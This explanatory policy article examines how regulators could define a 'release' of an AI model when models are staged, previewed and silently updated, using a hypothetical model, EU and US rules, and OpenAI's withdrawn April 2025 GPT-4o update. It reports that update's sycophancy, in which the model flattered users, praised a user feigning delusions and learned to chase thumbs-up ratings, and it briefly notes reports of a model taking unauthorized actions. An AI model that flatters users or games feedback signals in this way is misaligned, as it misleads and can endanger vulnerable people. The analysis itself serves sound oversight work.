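# Defining a model release for regulation when AI models are updated silently and rolled out in stages

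## How AI models reach users, and why rules on timing need a release date

In AI regulation, a release is the event by which a developer makes an AI model available to other people. Some laws and company policies require the developer to publish a report, give a government early access, or observe a waiting period before the release. A timing rule ties a duty or a waiting period to the date of a model's release. It works only if the developer and the regulator can agree which event was the release and what day it happened. They usually can for a car or a printed book, but AI developers bring a model to the public in small steps and keep changing it afterwards, so any of several steps could count as the release.

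### From training to update

To illustrate the steps, this section uses a hypothetical model called Heron. Its developer plans to offer it in a chat app and through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

Heron's training starts with a pre-training run, a large first stage that uses broad data such as web pages and computer code. The run sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Lawmakers measure the size of a pre-training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Heron's run ends on January 10, and the resulting model has wide abilities but is a poor assistant.

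Post-training is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, explains the procedure. Engineers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in one updated model.

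Post-training has no natural end. Heron's engineers save the weights repeatedly, and by March they have several candidate snapshots, which are fixed, identifiable versions of the model. One candidate writes better code, and another answers medical questions more cautiously. So "Heron" already refers to several related versions before anyone outside the company has seen it.

On March 9 employees start using a candidate in their own work, perhaps to help build Heron's successor. This internal use can go on for months. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, reports that Anthropic began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on February 24 of that year and that the public still had no access four months later. Formal testing takes place during the same period. At OpenAI it includes fixed sets of test questions, hands-on trials by experienced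 staff and safety evaluations that can block a launch. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, people inside and outside the company also try to provoke harmful behaviour. Heron's outside testers get access on March 20.

Ordinary users may next use the model without knowing it, in an A/B test, where the developer serves two versions to different groups and compares the results. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users after a candidate model has gone through its safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Heron's test begins on April 6 with 1% of the chat app's users.

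A limited preview follows on April 20, for forty chosen companies. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to select partners first. A preview may not lead to a wider release. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Although the model had a system card and outside users, most people would say that Anthropic had not released it.

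Heron does go further. On May 11 the company begins a staged rollout, giving the new version to a growing share of users, and on May 14 it reaches general availability, when any eligible customer can use it. A customer in Paris may become eligible later than one in Chicago, so one model can have several dates of general availability. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, examines models that arrived late in those markets or never arrived.

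Then the developer changes the model, and on July 8 customers who request "heron" start getting answers from a new snapshot. An alias is a name, like "heron", that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced one alias of the Chinese developer DeepSeek through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. A silent update is a change that materially affects how a deployed service behaves and that the provider does not disclose.

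| Day | What happens to Heron | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Pre-training run ends | The research team |
| March 9 | Internal use begins | Employees |
| March 20 | Outside testing begins | A few testers |
| April 6 | A/B test begins | 1% of chat users, mostly unaware of it |
| April 20 | Limited preview opens | Forty chosen companies |
| May 11 | Staged rollout begins | A growing share of users |
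| May 14 | General availability | Any eligible customer |
| July 8 | The alias moves to a new snapshot | The same customers, under the same name |

### The parts of the service around the weights

People who use the chat app interact with more than Heron's weights. The provider puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, at the start of each conversation. Safety classifiers, filters that are often small models themselves, screen requests and answers and block some of them. A router chooses which model answers, so an easy question may go to a cheaper model than Heron. Tools let the model do things such as search the web or run code.

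The provider can change each of these parts in an afternoon without touching the weights, and the effect can be large. Connecting the right tool, for example, can let a model that could only write programs run them too. Abraham and Bucknall group these parts into a "system layer", along with retrieval (fetching documents for the model to read) and the amount of computing used for each answer, and separate it from the "model layer" of the weights. By their definition, an undisclosed change to a filter or a router can be a silent update even when the weights don't change.

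### Kinds of timing rule

Five kinds of rule come up repeatedly.

- Publish before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they publicly deploy a frontier model.
- Notify in advance. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
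- Wait a fixed period. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, before it applies the model to research on improving future models' capabilities, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.
- Report within days of an event. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log changes to parts such as the system prompt or the router within a fixed window.
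- Exempt what came before a cut-off date. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025, and models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

These examples measure time from different events. SB 53 uses public deployment. The executive order counts back from the day the trusted partners get the model. Public release typically comes later, so the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic's 14-day period starts when training ends and holds back research, so it would apply even if the company never sold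 the model.

A mandatory waiting period can also leave the public with a worse model, because firms may declare their models finished earlier. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that race to release. Each firm's model gets better and safer with development time, but whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market. Suppose that both would release at time *t\** without any rule, and that a regulator then makes them wait for a period Δ after announcing that the model is finished. The firms respond by announcing at *t\** − Δ, or at once if the wait is longer than *t\**. With *t\** at month 12 and a two-month wait, they announce in month 10 and still release in month 12, but the public gets the month-10 model instead of the better and safer month-12 one.

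That result rests on Qi's assumption that development stops at the announcement, as it does for a drug under review. Heron's developer could keep training during the wait and move the alias to a better snapshot the day after it ends. Users would lose little quality, but the regulator would have reviewed a model that nobody uses any more. Whether the developer can do this depends on whether the rule treats the later snapshot as a new release.

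### Slowing products while leaving research free

One reason to regulate release in particular is misuse, since criminals cannot use a model they cannot reach. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues mostly against such delays, but it grants that holding back the first models with a real potential for catastrophic misuse probably lowers the risk in the short term. It also grants that a public model helps rivals, who can use it in their own AI research or train their models on its outputs. Another reason is competition, which in Qi's model pushes firms to release earlier than would be best for society. In that model, a minimum quality standard at release can correct this, but a delay alone cannot.

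Safety work happens during research and needs capable models to study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to slow down, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Pacing is meant to give companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic later paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei would still limit some research, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlines legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

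The main objection is that release is too late to intervene. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that testing before release suits cars, toys and medical devices, where the danger falls mainly on the customer. An AI model used inside a laboratory, however, may already be shaping its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that delay widens the gap between what companies have and what the public has seen, which leaves society less prepared and concentrates power. It tentatively advises slowing public release only if development and internal use slow down too.

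This is a strong objection to relying on release rules alone. A release still has to be defined, because anyone who wants to measure or limit the gap between internal and public models needs to date both the start of internal use and the public release.

Rules that delay only products depend more than other rules on how "release" is defined. A limit on training can be set in FLOP, but a rule that leaves training, experiments and internal use unrestricted has release as its only boundary. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in a passage reposted by Willison (2026), notes that companies recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay cuts into the time they have to earn it back. This gives companies a strong reason to call their next step a test, a preview or an update. Often the label will be accurate,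 because engineers had good uses for all three long before anyone proposed to regulate them.

### Four questions for any definition

Whoever drafts a timing rule has to settle four things, openly or by default.

1. Which thing is released: one snapshot, everything sold under a name, or the whole service with its prompt, filters, router and tools?
2. How much change makes it a new thing?
3. Who must have access before it counts as released?
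4. On which day does that happen?

A rule might require Heron's developer to publish a safety report before release. If release occurs when the first member of the public can receive the model's answers, the A/B test counts and the report is due before April 6. The deadline is April 20 if release means access for selected customers, May 11 if it means the staged rollout, and May 14 if it means general availability. The deadline for one model can therefore vary by 38 days even when nobody disputes the facts. The July 8 update may or may not require a second report, depending on the first two answers.

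### Two ways to fail

If the drafter defines a release narrowly, as the general availability of a model under a new name, Heron's developer can avoid the rule by keeping the model in "preview" while the number of companies using it grows from forty to four thousand, or by shipping the successor as an update to Heron. Developers can also miss the definition without intending to evade it. DeepSeek kept its old alias so that customers' software would keep working. Under a rule that counted names, this would have been one release, although the company's notes record ten.

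A broad definition, under which any change that affects the service's answers is a release, closes those routes but also covers every bug fix. A provider would have to file a report to correct a typing error in the system prompt, or to tighten a filter the same day somebody finds a way around it. Combined with a 30-day wait, the definition becomes dangerous, because the provider would have to leave a known fault in place for a month. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

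How many kinds of change a rule can cover depends on what it requires for each one. Requiring a one-line entry in a public log for every change would be a small burden, but requiring a month's wait for every change would stop ordinary maintenance. A rule could exempt small changes and let developers judge which ones are small, but developers can misjudge. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and one lesson it drew afterwards was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

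## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned that lesson from a GPT-4o update it withdrew within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update. On May 2, 2025, OpenAI gave a fuller account of the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

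### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it on April 25. That day it added a short entry to its *Model Release Notes* about better memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responded. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the company shared no new benchmark results and that developers could not yet get the new version through the API.

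Users complained at once. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) highlights a Reddit post in which the model called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". VentureBeat (2025) described a more serious case, in which a user pretended to have paranoid delusions and the model praised the user for clear thinking and self-trust. OpenAI listed fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the update's effects.

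Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, a quick fix that reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported Altman's announcement on April 29 that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow later that day. For part of that week, two people who both chose "GPT-4o" could be talking to different models.

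### One of several updates under one name

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, but its release notes have six entries announcing updates or improvements to the model between August 2024 and April 25, 2025. OpenAI may have considered one of them minor, or left out the one it had just withdrawn.

The entries describe quite different amounts of change. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet specify how the answers differed. The January 2025 update moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and made it use more emoji. The March update improved its coding and how closely it followed instructions. OpenAI kept the public name GPT-4o until it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

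OpenAI staff internally called the April version HH and the March version GG, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI could therefore have met a rule requiring a distinct public label for each version by publishing the labels it already had.

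### How training produced the flattery

The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

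During reinforcement learning, an answer's score depends on all the reward signals and their weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the main signal counts for 60% and user feedback for 40%, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed.

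OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar diagnosis from inside the company, that the training gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

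Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. A rule that applies only to changes that are substantial on their own could therefore exclude every change in an update like this one, despite their combined effect.

### What the checks found

The update went through every kind of check that OpenAI then used.

Results generally looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. However, none of the tests in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of the process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

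The safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions, for example about suicide or health. OpenAI's account mentions no failure on any of them, but a model can refuse to help criminals and still flatter other users. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem when some of them said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the formal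 test reports never used the word "sycophancy". But if the newspaper's version is right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

In the small A/B test, users liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that engineers had made many candidates and tested a handful on users, and that HH stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the new training signal had rewarded the model for earning. The test was therefore poorly suited to detecting that the model had learned to please people too well.

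OpenAI then released the update on the strength of good quantitative results, despite some testers' subjective doubts. A week later, it called this the wrong decision.

### Why nothing marked it as a release

Many rules would need some outward sign of a release, and this update gave very few. It had no new model name, advance announcement or system card, so a rule triggered by any of these would have missed it. OpenAI published system cards only for big new launches. The entry it posted on the Friday mentioned neither the new reward signal nor any known weakness.

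The first outside users also got HH before the rollout. OpenAI said that the A/B test included a small number of people, but not how many or when it ran. For a product with 500 million weekly users, one person in a thousand would be half a million people. If access by any member of the public counts as a release, HH was released before April 24, and so were the rejected candidates in the same test. A drafter who wants the definition to cover HH but not the rejected candidates needs another criterion, such as the developer's decision to make one version the default.

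Withdrawing HH returned users to GG, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI went back to GG because it did not want to lose the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was live for less than a week, so it cannot have caused all of these cases. They make the March update, which OpenAI did not withdraw, look at least as important as the April one.

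### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to explain known limitations when announcing them. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to have volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch.

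OpenAI has usually kept its promise to announce changes but has seldom listed limitations. The table lists selected changes from the model release notes. The last row comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate page about the product.

| Change under an existing name | When it happened | Date of OpenAI's entry | Known limitations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's system instructions | By May 12, 2025 | May 12, 2025 | No |
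| o4-mini, new snapshot | Less than a week before June 6, 2025 | None until the withdrawal on June 6 | No |
| Advanced Voice, more natural speech | June 7, 2025 | June 7, 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Instant, answers to people in distress | October 3, 2025 | October 3, 2025 | No |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, less thinking time | January 10, 2026 | February 4, 2026 | No |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, tone | March 16, 2026 | March 16, 2026 | No |
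| GPT-6 Pro, speed and use of tools | October 16, 2026 | October 16, 2026 | No |

The o4-mini case is the clearest lapse. About a month after making its promise, OpenAI deployed a snapshot intended to improve the length of answers. Its release notes have no entry for the deployment and mention the snapshot only because OpenAI withdrew it after automated monitoring detected more flagged content. In *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, a user guessed that the snapshot explained why an ordinary rewriting request had kept triggering flags. Release notes don't show how many other snapshots OpenAI deployed without an entry, so the table probably makes OpenAI's record look somewhat better than it was.

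An unintended change can persist. In January, OpenAI meant to shorten thinking time on the Standard and Light settings, and accidentally shortened it on the Extended setting. It restored the Extended setting on February 4, more than three weeks later.

OpenAI spreads its announcements over several pages, so they also take some effort to follow. The model release notes omit a June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol. A later system card links to an item about the June update in the ChatGPT release notes, and OpenAI announced the August update in a separate post, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

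OpenAI has gone further on system cards than it promised. It deployed an update for people in distress on October 3, 2025, and published safety results 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). By August 2026, the card came out on the day of the update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers new versions of two models that kept their names, and labels them "August" to distinguish them from the "July" versions still running in other OpenAI products. It also reports separate scores for the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) similarly covers an update from October 2026. An update like the one of April 2025 would be much more likely to get a public safety document today, though OpenAI still decides which updates get one.

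The model release notes up to August 2026 show no sign of the alpha phase. This is weak evidence, because the notes record what OpenAI ships and might never include an opt-in test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports results from a sycophancy test that OpenAI built. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with the GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The August 2026 card has no section on sycophancy, although it reports tests for emotional reliance.

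It is harder to tell whether bad behaviour now blocks a launch, because outsiders rarely hear about updates that a company stops. The August 2026 card does describe one hard decision. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of replies from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The new model still did better than the May version, which scored 85.2%, so the decision was not reckless. But OpenAI had again given reassuring results from live users more weight than a warning from another test, which it had promised to be more careful about.

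Flattery was a problem again in 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's notices, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT on October 29 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The change reached free users and those on the cheapest paid plan. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the main GPT-6 model unchanged and got the new version only after reaching their message limits.

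## When an updated model is still the same model

After the October 2026 update, ChatGPT offered two versions of GPT-6 under one name. Whether the newer version was a new model depends on how a regulation defines "the same model". The definition could require the same name, the same weights, the same pre-training run or the same abilities, and these tests often give different results.

### Four tests of identity

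The easiest test to apply is whether the model's name has changed, because anyone can check it. But the developer chooses the name, and OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for every version of that model.

A regulator could test exactly whether a model's weights have changed by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file that holds them, since any change to the weights would change the fingerprint. However, every step of training changes the weights, so under this test each candidate snapshot that Heron's engineers saved in March would be a new model. So would a quantised copy, which stores the weights with less numerical precision so that the model costs less to run.

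A test based on the pre-training run groups more versions together, because it counts every snapshot that descends from one run as the same model, whatever the developer calls it and however much post-training it has had. The developer knows which run a version came from, but outsiders often don't.

Abilities are closest to what safety rules are about, and they are the hardest to turn into a test. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Their preferred method scores both versions on several broad abilities and adds up the differences. If the original scores *o*₁ to *o*ₙ and the altered version scores *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the distance between them is

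*d* = |*o*₁ − *a*₁| + |*o*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*o*ₙ − *a*ₙ|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a version counts as a new model if its distance from an earlier version is above 2, and that a developer ships four updates which each raise a different ability by 0.6. The changes add up to a distance of 2.4 between the original and the last version. A regulator would miss the new model by comparing each version only with the one before it, or by looking only at the largest change in any one ability, which is still 0.6. The study leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

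The same study considers comparing the two versions' answers question by question, with a score that corrects for chance. The score is observed agreement minus expected agreement, divided by one minus expected agreement. If two versions agree on 90% of questions and unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree on 60%, the score is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. This comparison can detect narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

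A test of abilities could easily have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a "propensity profile" to measure how a model tends to behave, but they leave that to future work.

The table compares four possible successors with the Heron that went on sale in May.

| New version | Same name | Same weights | Same pre-training run | Same abilities |
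|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Usually | No | Yes | Probably a little worse |
| July 8 snapshot behind the alias | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Reasoning model trained from the old base | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model from a new pre-training run, sold as "heron" | Yes | No | No | Probably not |

### The EU rule: one pre-training run, one model

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops a model with a wide range of uses and puts it on the EU market. As a guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in the "systemic risk" class, whose providers must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

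The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify a model by its large pre-training run. The lifecycle begins when that run starts, and anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after it reaches the market, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

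The European Commission treats every version from one provider's pre-training run as the same model "for now", for legal certainty, because it could not find a good line between changes that matter and changes that don't. It reasons that developers blur the boundaries between models when they distil a model by training another on its outputs, quantise it, or merge the weights of several models into one. In an online FAQ, it adds that providers make small changes all the time and sometimes sell a heavily retrained model under a new name.

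The rule gives certainty mainly to the provider. The Commission concedes that outsiders may need non-public technical details to tell whether a release is a new model. For example, the January 2025 update to GPT-4o moved the training data cutoff forward. Under the EU rule, the result was the same model if OpenAI continued training the existing one on newer data, but a new model under the old name if it started a fresh pre-training run. OpenAI's release notes are consistent with either possibility.

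Under this rule, the provider's duties are continuous. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout the model's life. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on training summaries, the provider must update its public summary of the training data every six months, or sooner if new data changes it materially. The EU Code of Practice, covered in the next section, addresses how much new assessment a particular update needs.

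An update is also not a new "placing on the market", which means the first time a provider makes the model available in the EU. A waiting period tied to that term would apply to Heron once, in the spring, and not again until the developer had a new pre-training run. The July 8 update could double Heron's skill at hacking without starting a new waiting period.

The Commission considered a stricter rule in a draft published in April 2025 by the AI Office, the unit that supervises these models. The draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), separated "distinct models" from "model versions". A provider's own later training would have produced a distinct model if it exceeded a compute threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the basic duties, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the duties on systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of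 the two texts, confirms that the final guidelines apply a compute threshold only to other companies, not to the original provider. The AI Office had warned that this part of the draft, particularly its focus on pre-training, was especially likely to change as the technology did.

### When another company modifies the model

Companies often fine-tune models they did not make. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

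If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold for the modification is 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the threshold for the model's class. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number to treat large and small models equally. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on. A company that retrains all the weights on *M* new tokens uses about 6 × *P* × *M*. This exceeds a third of the original compute when *M* is more than a third of *D*, whatever the model's size. If the original model trained on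 15 trillion tokens, the company would have to use more than 5 trillion new ones to exceed the threshold.

Under the substitute figure, a company that modifies the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model but cannot estimate the model's training compute faces a threshold three times lower than a company that knows it. If the original model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is thirty times lower. A developer that keeps its training compute secret may therefore cause companies that build on its model to face more duties. This hardly matters for now, because the Commission expects few modifications to reach either threshold.

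A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them, which is less than the original provider must document. But if the original model had systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

Training compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that some methods of fine-tuning alter behaviour with far less compute than others, and that removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Quantisation uses no training compute, so it can never reach the one-third threshold. A company that fine-tuned a model to be expert in biological weapons might also stay well below it. Because the guidelines call the threshold "indicative", the Commission could still find that such a change was significant. But the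 European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines presents the threshold as the condition itself, and a small company that read only the FAQ would reasonably conclude that its change was not significant.

### Is the difference justified?

Suppose Heron took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and then receives another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If another company does the extra training, it has probably become the provider of a new model, because the added compute exceeds one-third of the original training compute. Heron would remain the same model if its own developer did the same training.

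There is a good case for treating the two companies differently. Heron's developer already has duties that apply to the model through every update, so calling the result a new model would add little except a second set of documents. The other company has no duties as a provider unless a rule assigns them, and a high threshold spares the many small firms that only adapt a model to their own needs. Although an original provider can assess its own modifications, the Commission also reasons that it cannot foresee how a modification this large by someone else would change the risk.

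This defence works for continuous duties but not for rules that depend on a one-time event, such as a waiting period before a model goes on the market or an exemption for older models. The original provider can make unlimited changes without starting a new waiting period or losing the exemption. The legal basis is also open to challenge. Under recital 97 of the Act, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", and the quoted words do not limit this to changes by other companies. The AI Office relied on them when its draft proposed a threshold for original providers, and a court could return to that reading.

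The asymmetry therefore seems reasonable for most of the AI Act's current requirements, but a legislature would be making a mistake if it copied the definition into a timing rule.

### Crossing a threshold after release

An update can move a model into a class with more duties even if it is still the same model. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the compute as cumulative.

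A developer might release a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then improve it with three rounds of reinforcement learning that use 10^25 FLOP each.

| Stage | Total FLOP | Frontier model in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| After round one | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| After round two | 10 × 10^25, exactly 10^26 | No, because the law requires more than 10^26 |
| After round three | 11 × 10^25, or 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

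Round three might improve the model less than round one did, but it is the round with legal consequences. California requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The version after round three is best read as a new frontier model, because no earlier version was a frontier model.

The EU also counts cumulative compute, but its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 of later reinforcement learning would pass it and become subject to the duties on systemic risk. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before pre-training starts, monitor it throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. Recital 111 of the Act describes the count as covering work done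 "prior to deployment", so a provider might argue that training after the first release is exempt. The guidelines suggest otherwise, and the provider still trains each new snapshot before deploying it.

Cases near a compute threshold will be hard to settle because the guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. If a developer reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 0.8 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25.

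### Three hard cases

Suppose that Heron's developer takes its old base, the model as it stood after pre-training, spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP teaching it to reason through long problems, and sells the result as "Osprey". Under the EU guidelines, Osprey is still the same model as Heron because they share a pre-training run, even though its name, weights and abilities are new and customers would consider it a different model. The April draft would have made it a distinct model, since its extra training is more than six times the proposed threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. When the AI Office wrote that draft, pre-training still accounted for the vast majority of the compute behind the most advanced models. As developers move more compute into later training, a shared pre-training run becomes a weaker sign that two models are similar.

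In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" and can pick up much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the compute. Under the guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, even those the developer discarded, unless the resulting data is publicly accessible, but it excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A student with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of its own training and 10^24 FLOP of generated answers therefore totals 7 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the EU threshold, even if training its teacher took 10^26 FLOP.

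A student model below the threshold may still have the duties that come with systemic risk. If it began with a large pre-training run of its own, it is a separate model. But if the developer made it by cutting down the teacher's weights and then distilling, it looks like later development of the same model and would keep the teacher's duties whatever its own total. The guidelines allow for a teacher and student to be legally one model, but they don't explain how to tell when this is so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

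New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the distillation provision and followed California's definition instead. Under that definition, a distilled model counts only if it passes 10^26 operations itself. Developers have one definition to follow in both states, but they can more easily release a small model with dangerous capabilities without a report.

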